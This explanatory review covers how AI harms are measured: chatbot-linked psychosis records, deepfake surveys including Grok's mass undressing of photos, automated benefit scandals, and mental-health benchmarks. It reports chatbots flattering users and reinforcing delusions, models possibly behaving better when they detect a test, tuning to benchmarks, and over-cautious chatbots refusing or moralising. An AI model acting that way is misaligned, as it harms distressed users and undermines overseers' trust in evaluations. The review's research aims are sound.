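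Collecting more case reports doesn't settle whether chatbots cause delusions. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions linked to AI, concludes that no reported case has established this. Most cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment, and many psychiatric histories come from the patients themselves or from the press. Case counts can also overstate the number of patients. The numbered "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* include an expert commentary and a literature review.

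A search of psychiatric records is more systematic because it starts from every patient in a health service, not just those a doctor chose to write about. Olsen and colleagues published the first such search in 2025, using records from a psychiatric service in Denmark. They looked for potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use among patients with any mental illness, not only for worsening psychosis.

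Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, asked the narrower question at an American university hospital. Their search had three steps:

1. Find notes from December 2022 to April 2026 that contained words related to AI, from patients who had received mental health care.
2. Keep only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.
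3. Read the notes and separate chatbot use that had made psychosis worse from harmless use, and from delusions about AI in patients with no recorded chatbot use.

The search yielded 73 patients, 28 of whom had psychosis that a chatbot had made worse. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and had apparently set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among the other patients. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in early psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors may also ask more questions, including about chatbots, when they first meet a patient.

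Bergson and colleagues give the prevalence as 0.013 percent, or 28 out of 215,712 patients. This is not a rate of harm among chatbot users, because it is unknown how many of those patients used one. The study also describes the denominator inconsistently, as everyone who received mental health care in one place and as people with a psychosis diagnosis in another. A case could be counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients sometimes disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, which a psychiatrist would need to know. It also notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, so there is no standard code to search for.

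Bergson and colleagues say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's rates for possible psychosis or mania, which are 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages. The similarity means very little, because their figure covers patients at a single hospital over more than three years, while OpenAI's cover ChatGPT users or messages in a week.

The timing of the cases is also hard to interpret. Twenty-four of the 28 date from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. But the number of ChatGPT users grew several times over in the same period, and once newspapers began to cover chatbot delusions, more clinicians would have known to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues accept that their study cannot show that GPT-4o caused the cases.

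### Where the designs agree and clash

The trials find almost no average effect on mental health, while psychiatrists describe people in serious trouble. Both can be right, because a harm that affects one user in several thousand would barely change an average, and a trial of 2,000 people would probably include no cases. Clinical records would not show a small harm spread across many users. If a million people each became slightly less satisfied with their friends, they would not see a psychiatrist about it.

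Findings conflict on whether chatbots replace human company. Zhang and colleagues found that more engaged users spent less time with people, but flattery had no effect on social time in the three-week trial, and warmth had no effect on social health over four weeks. Displacement may take longer than a month, Character.AI may attract people who were already withdrawing, or daily sessions of a few minutes may be too short to displace anything. A trial that randomly limited heavy users' time for several months could help separate these explanations, and would be easier to justify than one that asked people to use a companion app for hours a day.

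The clearest finding across the study designs is that users' approval is a poor guide to psychological effects. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 55 percent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them, although they found its advice no more useful. In Anthropic's logs, users also gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

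No single study design covers both severe and mild cases. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about AI, and that future studies follow people forward in time with access to their chat logs. Such a study could show whether the delusions or the heavy AI use came first, which a note written after the patient reaches hospital usually can't.

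## Measuring humiliation and lost trust among people who did not use the system

Company logs, trials and user surveys gather data from the people who use a system. A pupil shown in a fake nude image did not use the app that made it. The app's logs may contain her photograph and the fake image, but not how she felt or how many classmates saw it. Benefit claimants whom software flags as likely fraudsters, and viewers who come across a fake video, are also affected by systems they did not use, and the logs don't record how. Li and colleagues found that most recorded incidents involving generative AI harm people other than the user, so these methods leave a large gap. To fill it, researchers have surveyed the public, counted images, drawn on official inquiries and run experiments.

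### Adults shown in sexual deepfakes

The usual baseline is a survey in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). The survey covered 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023, and 2.2 percent said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them.

That figure covers only videos. Respondents who reported digitally altered sexual images were asked whether the material included a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake, so a woman shown only in fake photographs was not counted. Using the same survey, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) found in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* that 8.0 percent of respondents said someone had created an altered sexual image of them, compared with 1.2 percent for deepfake videos alone. The larger figure includes ordinary photo editing, so the true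 rate for AI-made images in 2023 was probably between the two.

Neither figure includes people who don't know an image of them exists. Researchers can find some of these people by searching for the images instead of asking people about them. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reports a study that did this for members of the US Congress. Searching works for a small group of well-known people but would be much harder for the general public. It also doesn't show whether anyone was distressed.

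Umbach and colleagues asked about feelings and harms, but each person answered about their most significant experience of any image abuse, which could be the sharing of a real photograph. About 61 percent reported at least one harm, and 33 percent reported harm to their mental health. There is no separate figure for deepfakes. The question also lacked a "no impact" option, and most people who wrote in their own answer said they had been unaffected.

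Men were more than twice as likely as women to say someone had created a deepfake video of them (1.6 versus 0.7 percent). But across all types of image abuse, women were 1.7 times as likely to report harm to their mental health, and men were more likely to find the experience funny or flattering. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) argues that a fake sexual image damages a woman's reputation more because people judge women's sexuality more harshly. Counting victims alone could therefore suggest that men are worse affected, even though women may suffer more harm.

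In a newer survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, 3.2 percent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes of someone without permission, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. This figure counts perpetrators and can't be converted into a number of victims, because one person may target a whole class. Those who shared images mostly said they did it for fun, which doesn't show how the people in the images felt. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes research on the effects on victims as scarce.

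### Children and teenagers

Surveys of young people give very different rates. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of the 586 who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 11 percent had seen content showing themselves, or about 5 percent of the whole sample. The question did not mention consent, and some of these teenagers had made the images themselves. It also missed anyone who had heard about an image of themselves but never seen it. The report cites a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child protection organisation, in which 6 percent said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes.

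Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, found a rate six times as high. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports a study in 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That figure is presumably extrapolated from a sample.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
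|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Young people | Being a direct victim of deepfake nudes | 6% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Having seen AI sexual content showing oneself | About 5% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Someone creating an AI nude of them without consent | 36% |
| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries | Sexual deepfakes of them in the past year | 4% in some countries |

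Steel's sample probably explains much of the difference. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form let their child take part, and those parents may have been unusual. Of the 936 teenagers who agreed, 264 gave an age outside the 13-to-17 range, which casts doubt on the panel's records. More than half of Steel's respondents had used AI to make a nude image of themselves, while 8 percent of Common Sense Media's had made any AI sexual content. Steel calls the 36 percent a lower bound because the survey left out adult perpetrators, but the figure looks too high for American teenagers in general.

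None of these rates measures humiliation, and the evidence for it comes mostly from individual cases. At a New Jersey high school in 2023, for example, boys made fake nudes of more than 30 girls. Common Sense Media reports that the girls felt humiliated and still had to attend classes with the boys. A better study would follow pupils like these for a year, record their attendance and friendships, and compare them with similar pupils at a school without such images. Its questions should describe what happened instead of asking about "abuse", because *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* found that teenagers were confused about how AI-made images relate to image-based sexual abuse.

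Common Sense Media also found signs of a more diffuse effect. Two thirds of teenagers were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a deepfake without their consent. Of those, 23 percent (about 15 percent of all teenagers) posted pictures of themselves less often, and 9 percent (about 6 percent of all teenagers) had deleted social media accounts. Many of them had presumably never appeared in a fake image. Some of this is sensible caution, but a girl who leaves the app where her friends make plans loses an easy way to join them, and no incident database would record that loss.

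### Why millions of Grok images are not millions of victims

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, often as a reply under the original picture. On 31 December, X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

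Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the French nonprofit AI Forensics, estimated the share that were sexual. The widely quoted hourly rate comes from researcher Genevieve Oh's analysis, which appears in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The highest total comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

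| Estimate | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or just over 3 million |

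These figures are compatible, since the periods and definitions differ. They are good evidence that Grok's safeguards had failed, but they don't measure harm.

Several images may show the same person. Conger and colleagues mention an older deepfake site with 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. At that ratio, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women, compared with 1.8 million if each woman appeared only once. The same person may appear less often in the images on X than on the older site, because only 6 percent of Bouchaud's sample showed public figures.

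The counts also include people who consented and people who don't exist. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that CCDH did not examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell whether a picture was already sexual before Grok edited it. Bouchaud found that users who summoned Grok in a reply were nearly always replying to somebody else's post. This suggests consent was rare, but many of those replies did not ask for an image, and the author of a post isn't always the person in the picture.

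Even among people who did not consent, distress need not be proportional to the number of images. A woman whose picture is edited 50 times may suffer far more than one who never finds the single edit of hers. Lawfare notes that X notified the original poster of each response, so every new image could be another act of harassment. Her family, colleagues or pupils might also see the images, which would matter more for humiliation than the number of versions.

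A falling count can be misleading too. After X restricted the feature, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell below 10 percent by mid-January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But Grok's own website and app could still produce more explicit images, and outsiders can't count images that users make privately. Access to public material is also limited. X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, from researching sexualised images on the platform, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

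To estimate the harm, researchers would have to identify a random sample of the people depicted and ask them what happened, without telling anyone about an image she would rather not know about. A safer option is to survey women who use X, whether or not they know of any such image, and compare their answers with those of women on other platforms.

### People wrongly accused by automated systems

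Official inquiries can investigate harm to non-users in more depth than surveys can, because they can demand documents and question the officials responsible. Two of the best-known inquiries concerned government benefits.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, calculated whether people had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then had no income and claimed benefits in the second half, the calculation would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully declared nothing. The government then expected her to disprove the debt. It unlawfully claimed money from more than 400,000 people in this way.

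A royal commission, which reported in 2023, gathered evidence through public hearings, written submissions and government documents. People described fear, shame and despair at being treated as cheats, and the mothers of two young men testified about their sons' suicides after debt notices. This is strong evidence of how the scheme affected individuals, but it doesn't show how many of the 400,000 were distressed. The people who gave evidence were not a random sample, and those who paid quickly or were too ashamed to speak may have had different experiences.

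Robodebt was hardly AI, since the averaging was simple arithmetic and the software did not learn from data. The harm came from an unlawful rule, which automation applied to far more people than officials could have handled by hand.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more AI. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the ones that scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. But officials also launched fraud investigations without the model, and strict rules let them reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. The model therefore caused only part of the harm, and perhaps none of the harm to some families.

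The parliamentary committee that published *Unprecedented Injustice* in 2020 mainly questioned ministers and officials to establish what they had known and done, so it was better placed to record the injustice than to measure parents' distress. Statistics Netherlands later linked official records to compare affected families with similar unaffected ones. In 2022 it reported no indication that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. That finding doesn't disprove any particular family's account, but it shows why, without a comparison group, a large number of children in care is weak evidence that the scandal caused their placement.

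Similar comparisons could work for distress. Researchers could match people who received wrongful debt notices with similar people who didn't, and compare their sick leave or prescriptions for depression before and after the notices. This would miss shame that didn't lead to a doctor's visit, but it would include people who would never write to an inquiry.

Researchers can also ask people what harms they expect from automated decisions. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) asked 400 students which of 14 harms they expected if AI used inferred personal data to predict who would drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. Students expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation. Women and non-white students were generally more concerned. These answers can help researchers choose survey questions, but they don't show what people have experienced. People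 whom an algorithm has rejected may not know that it was involved.

### An experiment on small slights

Small slights usually leave no paper trail, unlike a wrongful debt of thousands of dollars. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) showed how to measure one in a laboratory. Speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers, and they tested whether being repeatedly misunderstood affects people's mood and self-esteem.

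Researchers randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. Black participants who encountered many errors were more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem and less positive mood than those who encountered few. White participants did not show this pattern. The experiment suggests that an error an incident editor might record as a minor inconvenience can hurt one group while only annoying another.

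Because the researchers controlled the number of errors, they could test the effect of slights that are too small for most people to report. But four groups of about 27 people can reliably detect only large effects, so the experiment needs repeating with more people. The experiment also measured feelings after only one session, while real users may encounter these errors every day and either get used to them or become more discouraged.

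The participants were users, but the design could be adapted for people whom a system judges. Researchers could give volunteers a low score on a mock job application, attribute it at random to software or to a human recruiter, and tell them afterwards that the score was invented. Doing the same with fake nude images would be unethical, so evidence about those has to come from people who have already been harmed.

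### Whether fake videos deceive people or make them doubtful

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Some saw a short clip, and others saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that it is fake. Overall, only about 16 percent believed that Obama had made the insult, but another 33 percent weren't sure. Uncertainty was more common among those who saw a short clip without the reveal (35 to 37 percent) than among those who saw the full video (27.5 percent).

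People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may do more to spread uncertainty than to deceive. The experiment gives stronger evidence for an effect on uncertainty than for an effect on trust, because the researchers randomly assigned which video people saw, but not how unsure they were. Someone who already distrusted social media may have been quicker to doubt the clip. Everyone also saw some version of the deepfake, so the researchers could not compare their trust in the news with that of people who hadn't seen it.

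Warnings about deepfakes can create doubt even when there is no fake. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos and no better at spotting fakes. News coverage and school lessons about deepfakes could therefore contribute to the loss of trust that is attributed in surveys to the deepfakes themselves.

Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, and the benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested for this benefit in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. These false denials won back some support when participants had read about the scandal,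 but had little effect when participants had watched it on video.

So people still took video evidence seriously when the researchers ran the experiments, before convincing AI video became widely available. The result could be different now. The researchers also measured support for a politician, which is only an indirect sign of doubt because a loyal supporter may accept a denial without believing it.

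### Why a fall in trust is hard to blame on AI

Long-running surveys of trust in news show no clear break when deepfakes arrived. Gallup found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 68 percent in 1972 to 32 percent in 2016, before the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit in late 2017. It was 28 percent in 2025. The Reuters Institute's international *Digital News Report* found that 40 percent of people in 2025 said they trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in 2023, although AI-generated images had become much more common.

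Neither series rules out harm from AI. Without deepfakes, better journalism might have raised trust, and people can trust a newspaper while doubting videos from strangers. But political conflict, social media and journalists' own mistakes also affect trust. Almost everyone has heard of deepfakes, so an unexposed comparison group is hard to find.

Asking people directly about AI doesn't solve this. In Common Sense Media's survey, 65 percent of teenagers said that AI-generated sexual content affected their peers' trust in photos and videos at least to some extent. This result measures teenagers' opinions about other people, and it doesn't show whether they thought the effect was good or bad.

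*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025) reports better evidence from a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The researchers showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers trusted news slightly less, including the newspaper itself, but visited its website more often in the following days. Five months later, they were also slightly more likely to have kept their subscriptions.

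A survey on trust would have recorded only the decline. Going to a more reliable source is a sensible response to more fakes, and it is hard to call that psychological harm. But these people already read a serious newspaper. Someone without a source they trust might respond to the same lesson by giving up on news altogether.

### Telling warranted doubt from harmful doubt

Lost trust can reflect better judgement, so researchers need to know whether people are becoming more careful or merely more cynical. They can test this by showing people both genuine and fake clips. The invented figures below assume that one clip in ten is fake.

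| | Accept genuine clips | Accept fake clips | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| After becoming more careful | 88% | 30% | 86% |
| After becoming more cynical | 60% | 30% | 61% |

People who have become careful about video and people who have become cynical about it both believe fewer videos than before, so both might say in a survey that they trust video less. The careful group has mostly stopped believing fakes. The cynical group rejects as many fakes, but also many more genuine clips than the careful group, perhaps including evidence of a crime or a warning about a flood.

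Some mistakes do more harm than others, so accuracy isn't the only consideration. Someone who receives a video of a relative begging for money should probably check it even if most such videos are real. Doubt becomes harmful when its burden on a person outweighs the protection it gives. Anxiety may be part of that burden, but a test using genuine and fake clips can't detect it, so researchers would also have to ask people about it.

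Repeating the test every year would show whether doubt was growing. Fakes will improve, so people may accept more of them without having become more gullible. How often people accept genuine clips is a better measure of cynicism, if the researchers choose clips of similar quality on similar subjects each year. Even then, a decline would not show whether people had lost trust because of AI or because of a bitter election.

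## Testing models for psychological harm before release

Surveys, logs and inquiries can only reveal harm that has already happened. Before releasing a chatbot, a company can test how it replies to someone in distress, usually by having a second language model play that person. These tests are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they don't measure how the chatbot's replies affect people.

### How the tests work

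A test has five parts:

1. Scenario: for example, a student who has stopped sleeping believes he has discovered a new law of physics.
2. User: researchers script the user's messages, have a language model improvise them, or reuse a real person's messages.
3. Length: the conversation runs for a set number of turns, each made up of a message from the user and a reply.
4. Scoring guide: the researchers define good and harmful replies.
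5. Judge: a person or, more often, another language model applies the guide.

Scripted users, improvised users and real messages each have a drawback. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent fifteen chatbots the same 30 scripted messages from a user sliding into psychosis. That makes the comparison fair, but the scripted user gets worse whatever the chatbot writes. An improvised user can react, but each chatbot then faces a slightly different conversation. Real messages are the most realistic, but their writers were answering a different chatbot.

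The best-known early tests date from 2025. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, which has 16 cases of 12 turns each. Model judges score whether replies confirm delusions, enable harm or offer help. In Spiral-Bench, the open model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced user in 30 conversations of 20 turns, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points in 2025, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, though newer models have since replaced all three.

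### VERA-MH: suicide risk

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that covers only suicide risk. The test uses 100 personas: 30 at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. The personas also differ in age, isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. A language model plays each persona twice, for up to 30 turns.

The judge model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no. They cover five areas: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user towards human help, was supportive, and was clear about the limits of AI. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious faults first and stops at the first one it finds, so developers can see exactly what went wrong.

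Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report 20 percentages for each model instead of a single score. This preserves detail but makes it harder to say which model is safest.

A narrow test can also make a chatbot look better than it is. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests in which the company mpathic used role-plays designed by clinicians. The chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than signs of an eating disorder, which users may present as dieting or discipline.

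### DelusionEval: real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 extracts, most about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people. Moore, Anthis and colleagues had collected the logs from people who reported psychological harm. At each of the user's messages, the chatbot being tested receives the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. A judge model scores the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The researchers then discard the reply and move on to the user's next real message.

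GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviours in 16 percent of the scored replies, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o, 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 percent for a version of Grok 4.20. A model that does well on delusions can still do badly on self-harm or violence. The small model Qwen3.5-9B showed delusion-related behaviours in 13 percent of replies, but it discouraged harm in only 5 percent of the replies scored on that measure, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.4.

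The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, showed delusion-related behaviours in 86 percent of replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was 50 percent. They had chosen these conversations because the original replies were harmful, so a second attempt was likely to look better even if the model had not improved. The fall from 50 to 16 percent is therefore a fairer measure of progress. Any test that developers build from a model's known failures can exaggerate improvement in the same way.

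### What companies disclose before release

Companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. In October 2025 OpenAI published its first scores for emotional reliance and mental health, comparing two versions of GPT-5. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 51 to 98 percent for emotional reliance and from 27 to 93 percent for mental health. The following month, OpenAI made both tests part of its standard safety review before release, starting with GPT-5.1.

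OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder version in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as the models they replaced. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so part of the improvement may come from the same selection effect as in DelusionEval.

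The card also sets numerical thresholds for dangerous biological capabilities, but its section on mental health gives no score that would stop a release. OpenAI has slowed work on models over other risks. It paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns while it strengthened its protections, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

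A poor result can still lead to changes. In its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and released the model. People who use the same model through another company's app don't automatically get those instructions. Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports mixed results on a set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing.

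In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it because the model flattered users. OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

### Why scoring single replies can miss harm

OpenAI scores its simulated conversations by the percentage of replies that comply with policy. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 test conversations of 50 replies each, and 50 of each chatbot's 5,000 replies are harmful.

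| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of acceptable replies | 99% | 99% |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 50 | 1 |
| Harmful replies in each of those conversations | 1 | 50 |

A chatbot that makes occasional mistakes can get the same overall score as one that reinforces a single user's delusion throughout a conversation. A company could show the difference by also publishing the share of conversations with a harmful reply and the worst result in any conversation.

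Neither figure would help if every reply were acceptable on its own. For example, a companion-chatbot user may gradually stop seeing his friends while receiving only warm, attentive replies. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single reply in such a case needs to cross a safety threshold.

It is also hard to decide which friendly habits to count as faults. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes tests of ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7 percent of the time. A judge who always treated such encouragement as harmful would fail almost every model, but ignoring it might mean missing a cause of dependence.

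A chatbot's behaviour can also change as a conversation gets longer. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the extracts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. A company that tested only short conversations would underestimate this problem.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 810 simulated conversations of up to 10 turns. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as seeking permission for a risky action. Concerning chatbot behaviour increased over the conversation, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure, which probably explains part of the rise.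 Still, the finding fits how support can cause harm, since enthusiasm for a business plan may encourage most people but could lead someone in a manic episode to spend their savings.

Judging the whole conversation is therefore better than judging each reply, but it doesn't cover a relationship that lasts months. VERA-MH treats every conversation as independent, so the chatbot never talks to the same user twice. HumaneBench, a 2025 test of respect for users' wellbeing, consists of 800 single prompts, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. One of its developers acknowledges in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that questions about dependence require tracking over time, and describes a proposal to simulate a year of use. But researchers would have to decide in advance how a simulated user becomes dependent, which is one of the things they need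 to find out.

### Whether simulated users behave like distressed people

Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so Belli and colleagues changed the users' instructions to make them more realistic. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians found the users mostly realistic overall, but only somewhat realistic in how they communicated. The users also revealed their suicidal thoughts to exactly the intended degree only a minority of the time, though most mismatches were small. These mismatches matter because a person who hides their intentions is a much harder test for a chatbot than one who states them.

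Clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues were more positive, rating about 80 percent of exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1 percent as clearly artificial. However, plausible exchanges may not be typical. Belli and colleagues note that clinicians may be most familiar with therapy transcripts, while people tend to be more direct with chatbots. A better check would compare simulated conversations with real ones that users had agreed to share.

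Results can also depend on the personality of the simulated user. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users. A company that tested only one personality could reach the wrong conclusion about its model.

The chatbot being tested may also differ from the one people use. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software send messages directly to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ordinary ChatGPT interface and found large differences in behaviour. The same API also gave the opposite pattern of results two months later. The study covered only 56 conversations, but that is enough to show that a test result may not apply to the finished product or remain valid for long.

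Finally, a model may behave better when it detects a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots had recognised the simulated conversations as tests. But Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, so the problem could grow.

### Whether judges agree with clinicians

Agreement is highest when the questions are narrow. Whether a chatbot asked about suicide is easier to judge consistently than whether its reply was harmful. Clinicians using VERA-MH's scoring guide had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with one another, and the judge models agreed with clinicians about as well. Agreement was much lower for *MHSafeEval*, which covers a far wider range of harms.

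Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning individual replies were. Individual clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge model's and at 0.41 with each other's. A judge model may therefore be about as reliable as another clinician, but, as with the MIT tracker's severity scores, that is a low standard when the experts often disagree.

The same problem affects ImpactBench. Its judge matched the majority of an outside expert panel in 83 percent of cases, but on some behaviours the experts barely agreed with each other. A company could publish separate results for the behaviours on which experts agree and those on which they don't.

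### Whether scores predict harm to users

No one has yet shown that any of these tests predicts which chatbots will harm real users. MIT Media Lab says that ImpactBench's scores don't directly measure effects on people and have yet to be linked to real outcomes. Car engineers can use injury data to work out what the forces on a crash-test dummy would do to a person, but chatbot developers have no equivalent data for relating test scores to psychological harm.

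*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combines failure rates with estimates of how many American teenagers use each chatbot, how often they use it and how serious the situations are. On this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in scenarios about suicide attempts was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. The measure can help set priorities, but it depends partly on each product's popularity, and the paper cautions that it doesn't estimate how many people were harmed.

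In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared test results with an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot. They argue that companies should check real use as well as simulations. Several of them work for the chatbot's maker, so an outside team should repeat the audit. Even if the test results closely matched the audit, that would show only that the test predicts the chatbot's replies, not how those replies affect users.

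Researchers could test for that effect by randomly assigning volunteers to two versions of a chatbot with very different scores and following them for several months. The existing flattery trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues offers partial evidence, suggesting that a flattery score measures something that matters. Emotional reliance is harder to interpret, because the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues increased attachment but not measurable distress. A chatbot that encourages reliance could be causing harm that appears later, or people could simply like it.

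### Why testing is still worthwhile

A company can act on an obvious failure without proof that a test score predicts harm. If a chatbot gives a simulated suicidal user advice on methods, its developers should fix it before release. A trial would take weeks or months. Belli and colleagues estimate that running VERA-MH on one provider's model costs about $220.

Developers can also repeat the tests on every new version to look for deterioration, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Incident databases can't be used this way because people report harm only after release, if they report it at all.

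These benefits shrink if companies train their models to pass a particular test. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but anyone can read the personas and the scoring guide. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune a model to these materials or publish only its best results. An independent tester with a private set of personas could reduce these risks.

### When a cautious chatbot lets people down

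A chatbot can also avoid harmful replies by refusing to talk about anything painful, but refusals can themselves cause distress, as the survey by Chandra, Naik and colleagues showed. Referring everyone to a crisis line may be little better because people can easily ignore the referral, as Platformer points out.

Anthropic's results provide some evidence of this trade-off. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less flattering than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to be discouraging, dismissive or moralising. However, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely refuses harmless requests, so greater safety doesn't have to mean more refusals. A chatbot that politely steers every sad conversation towards a therapist can still have a low refusal rate.

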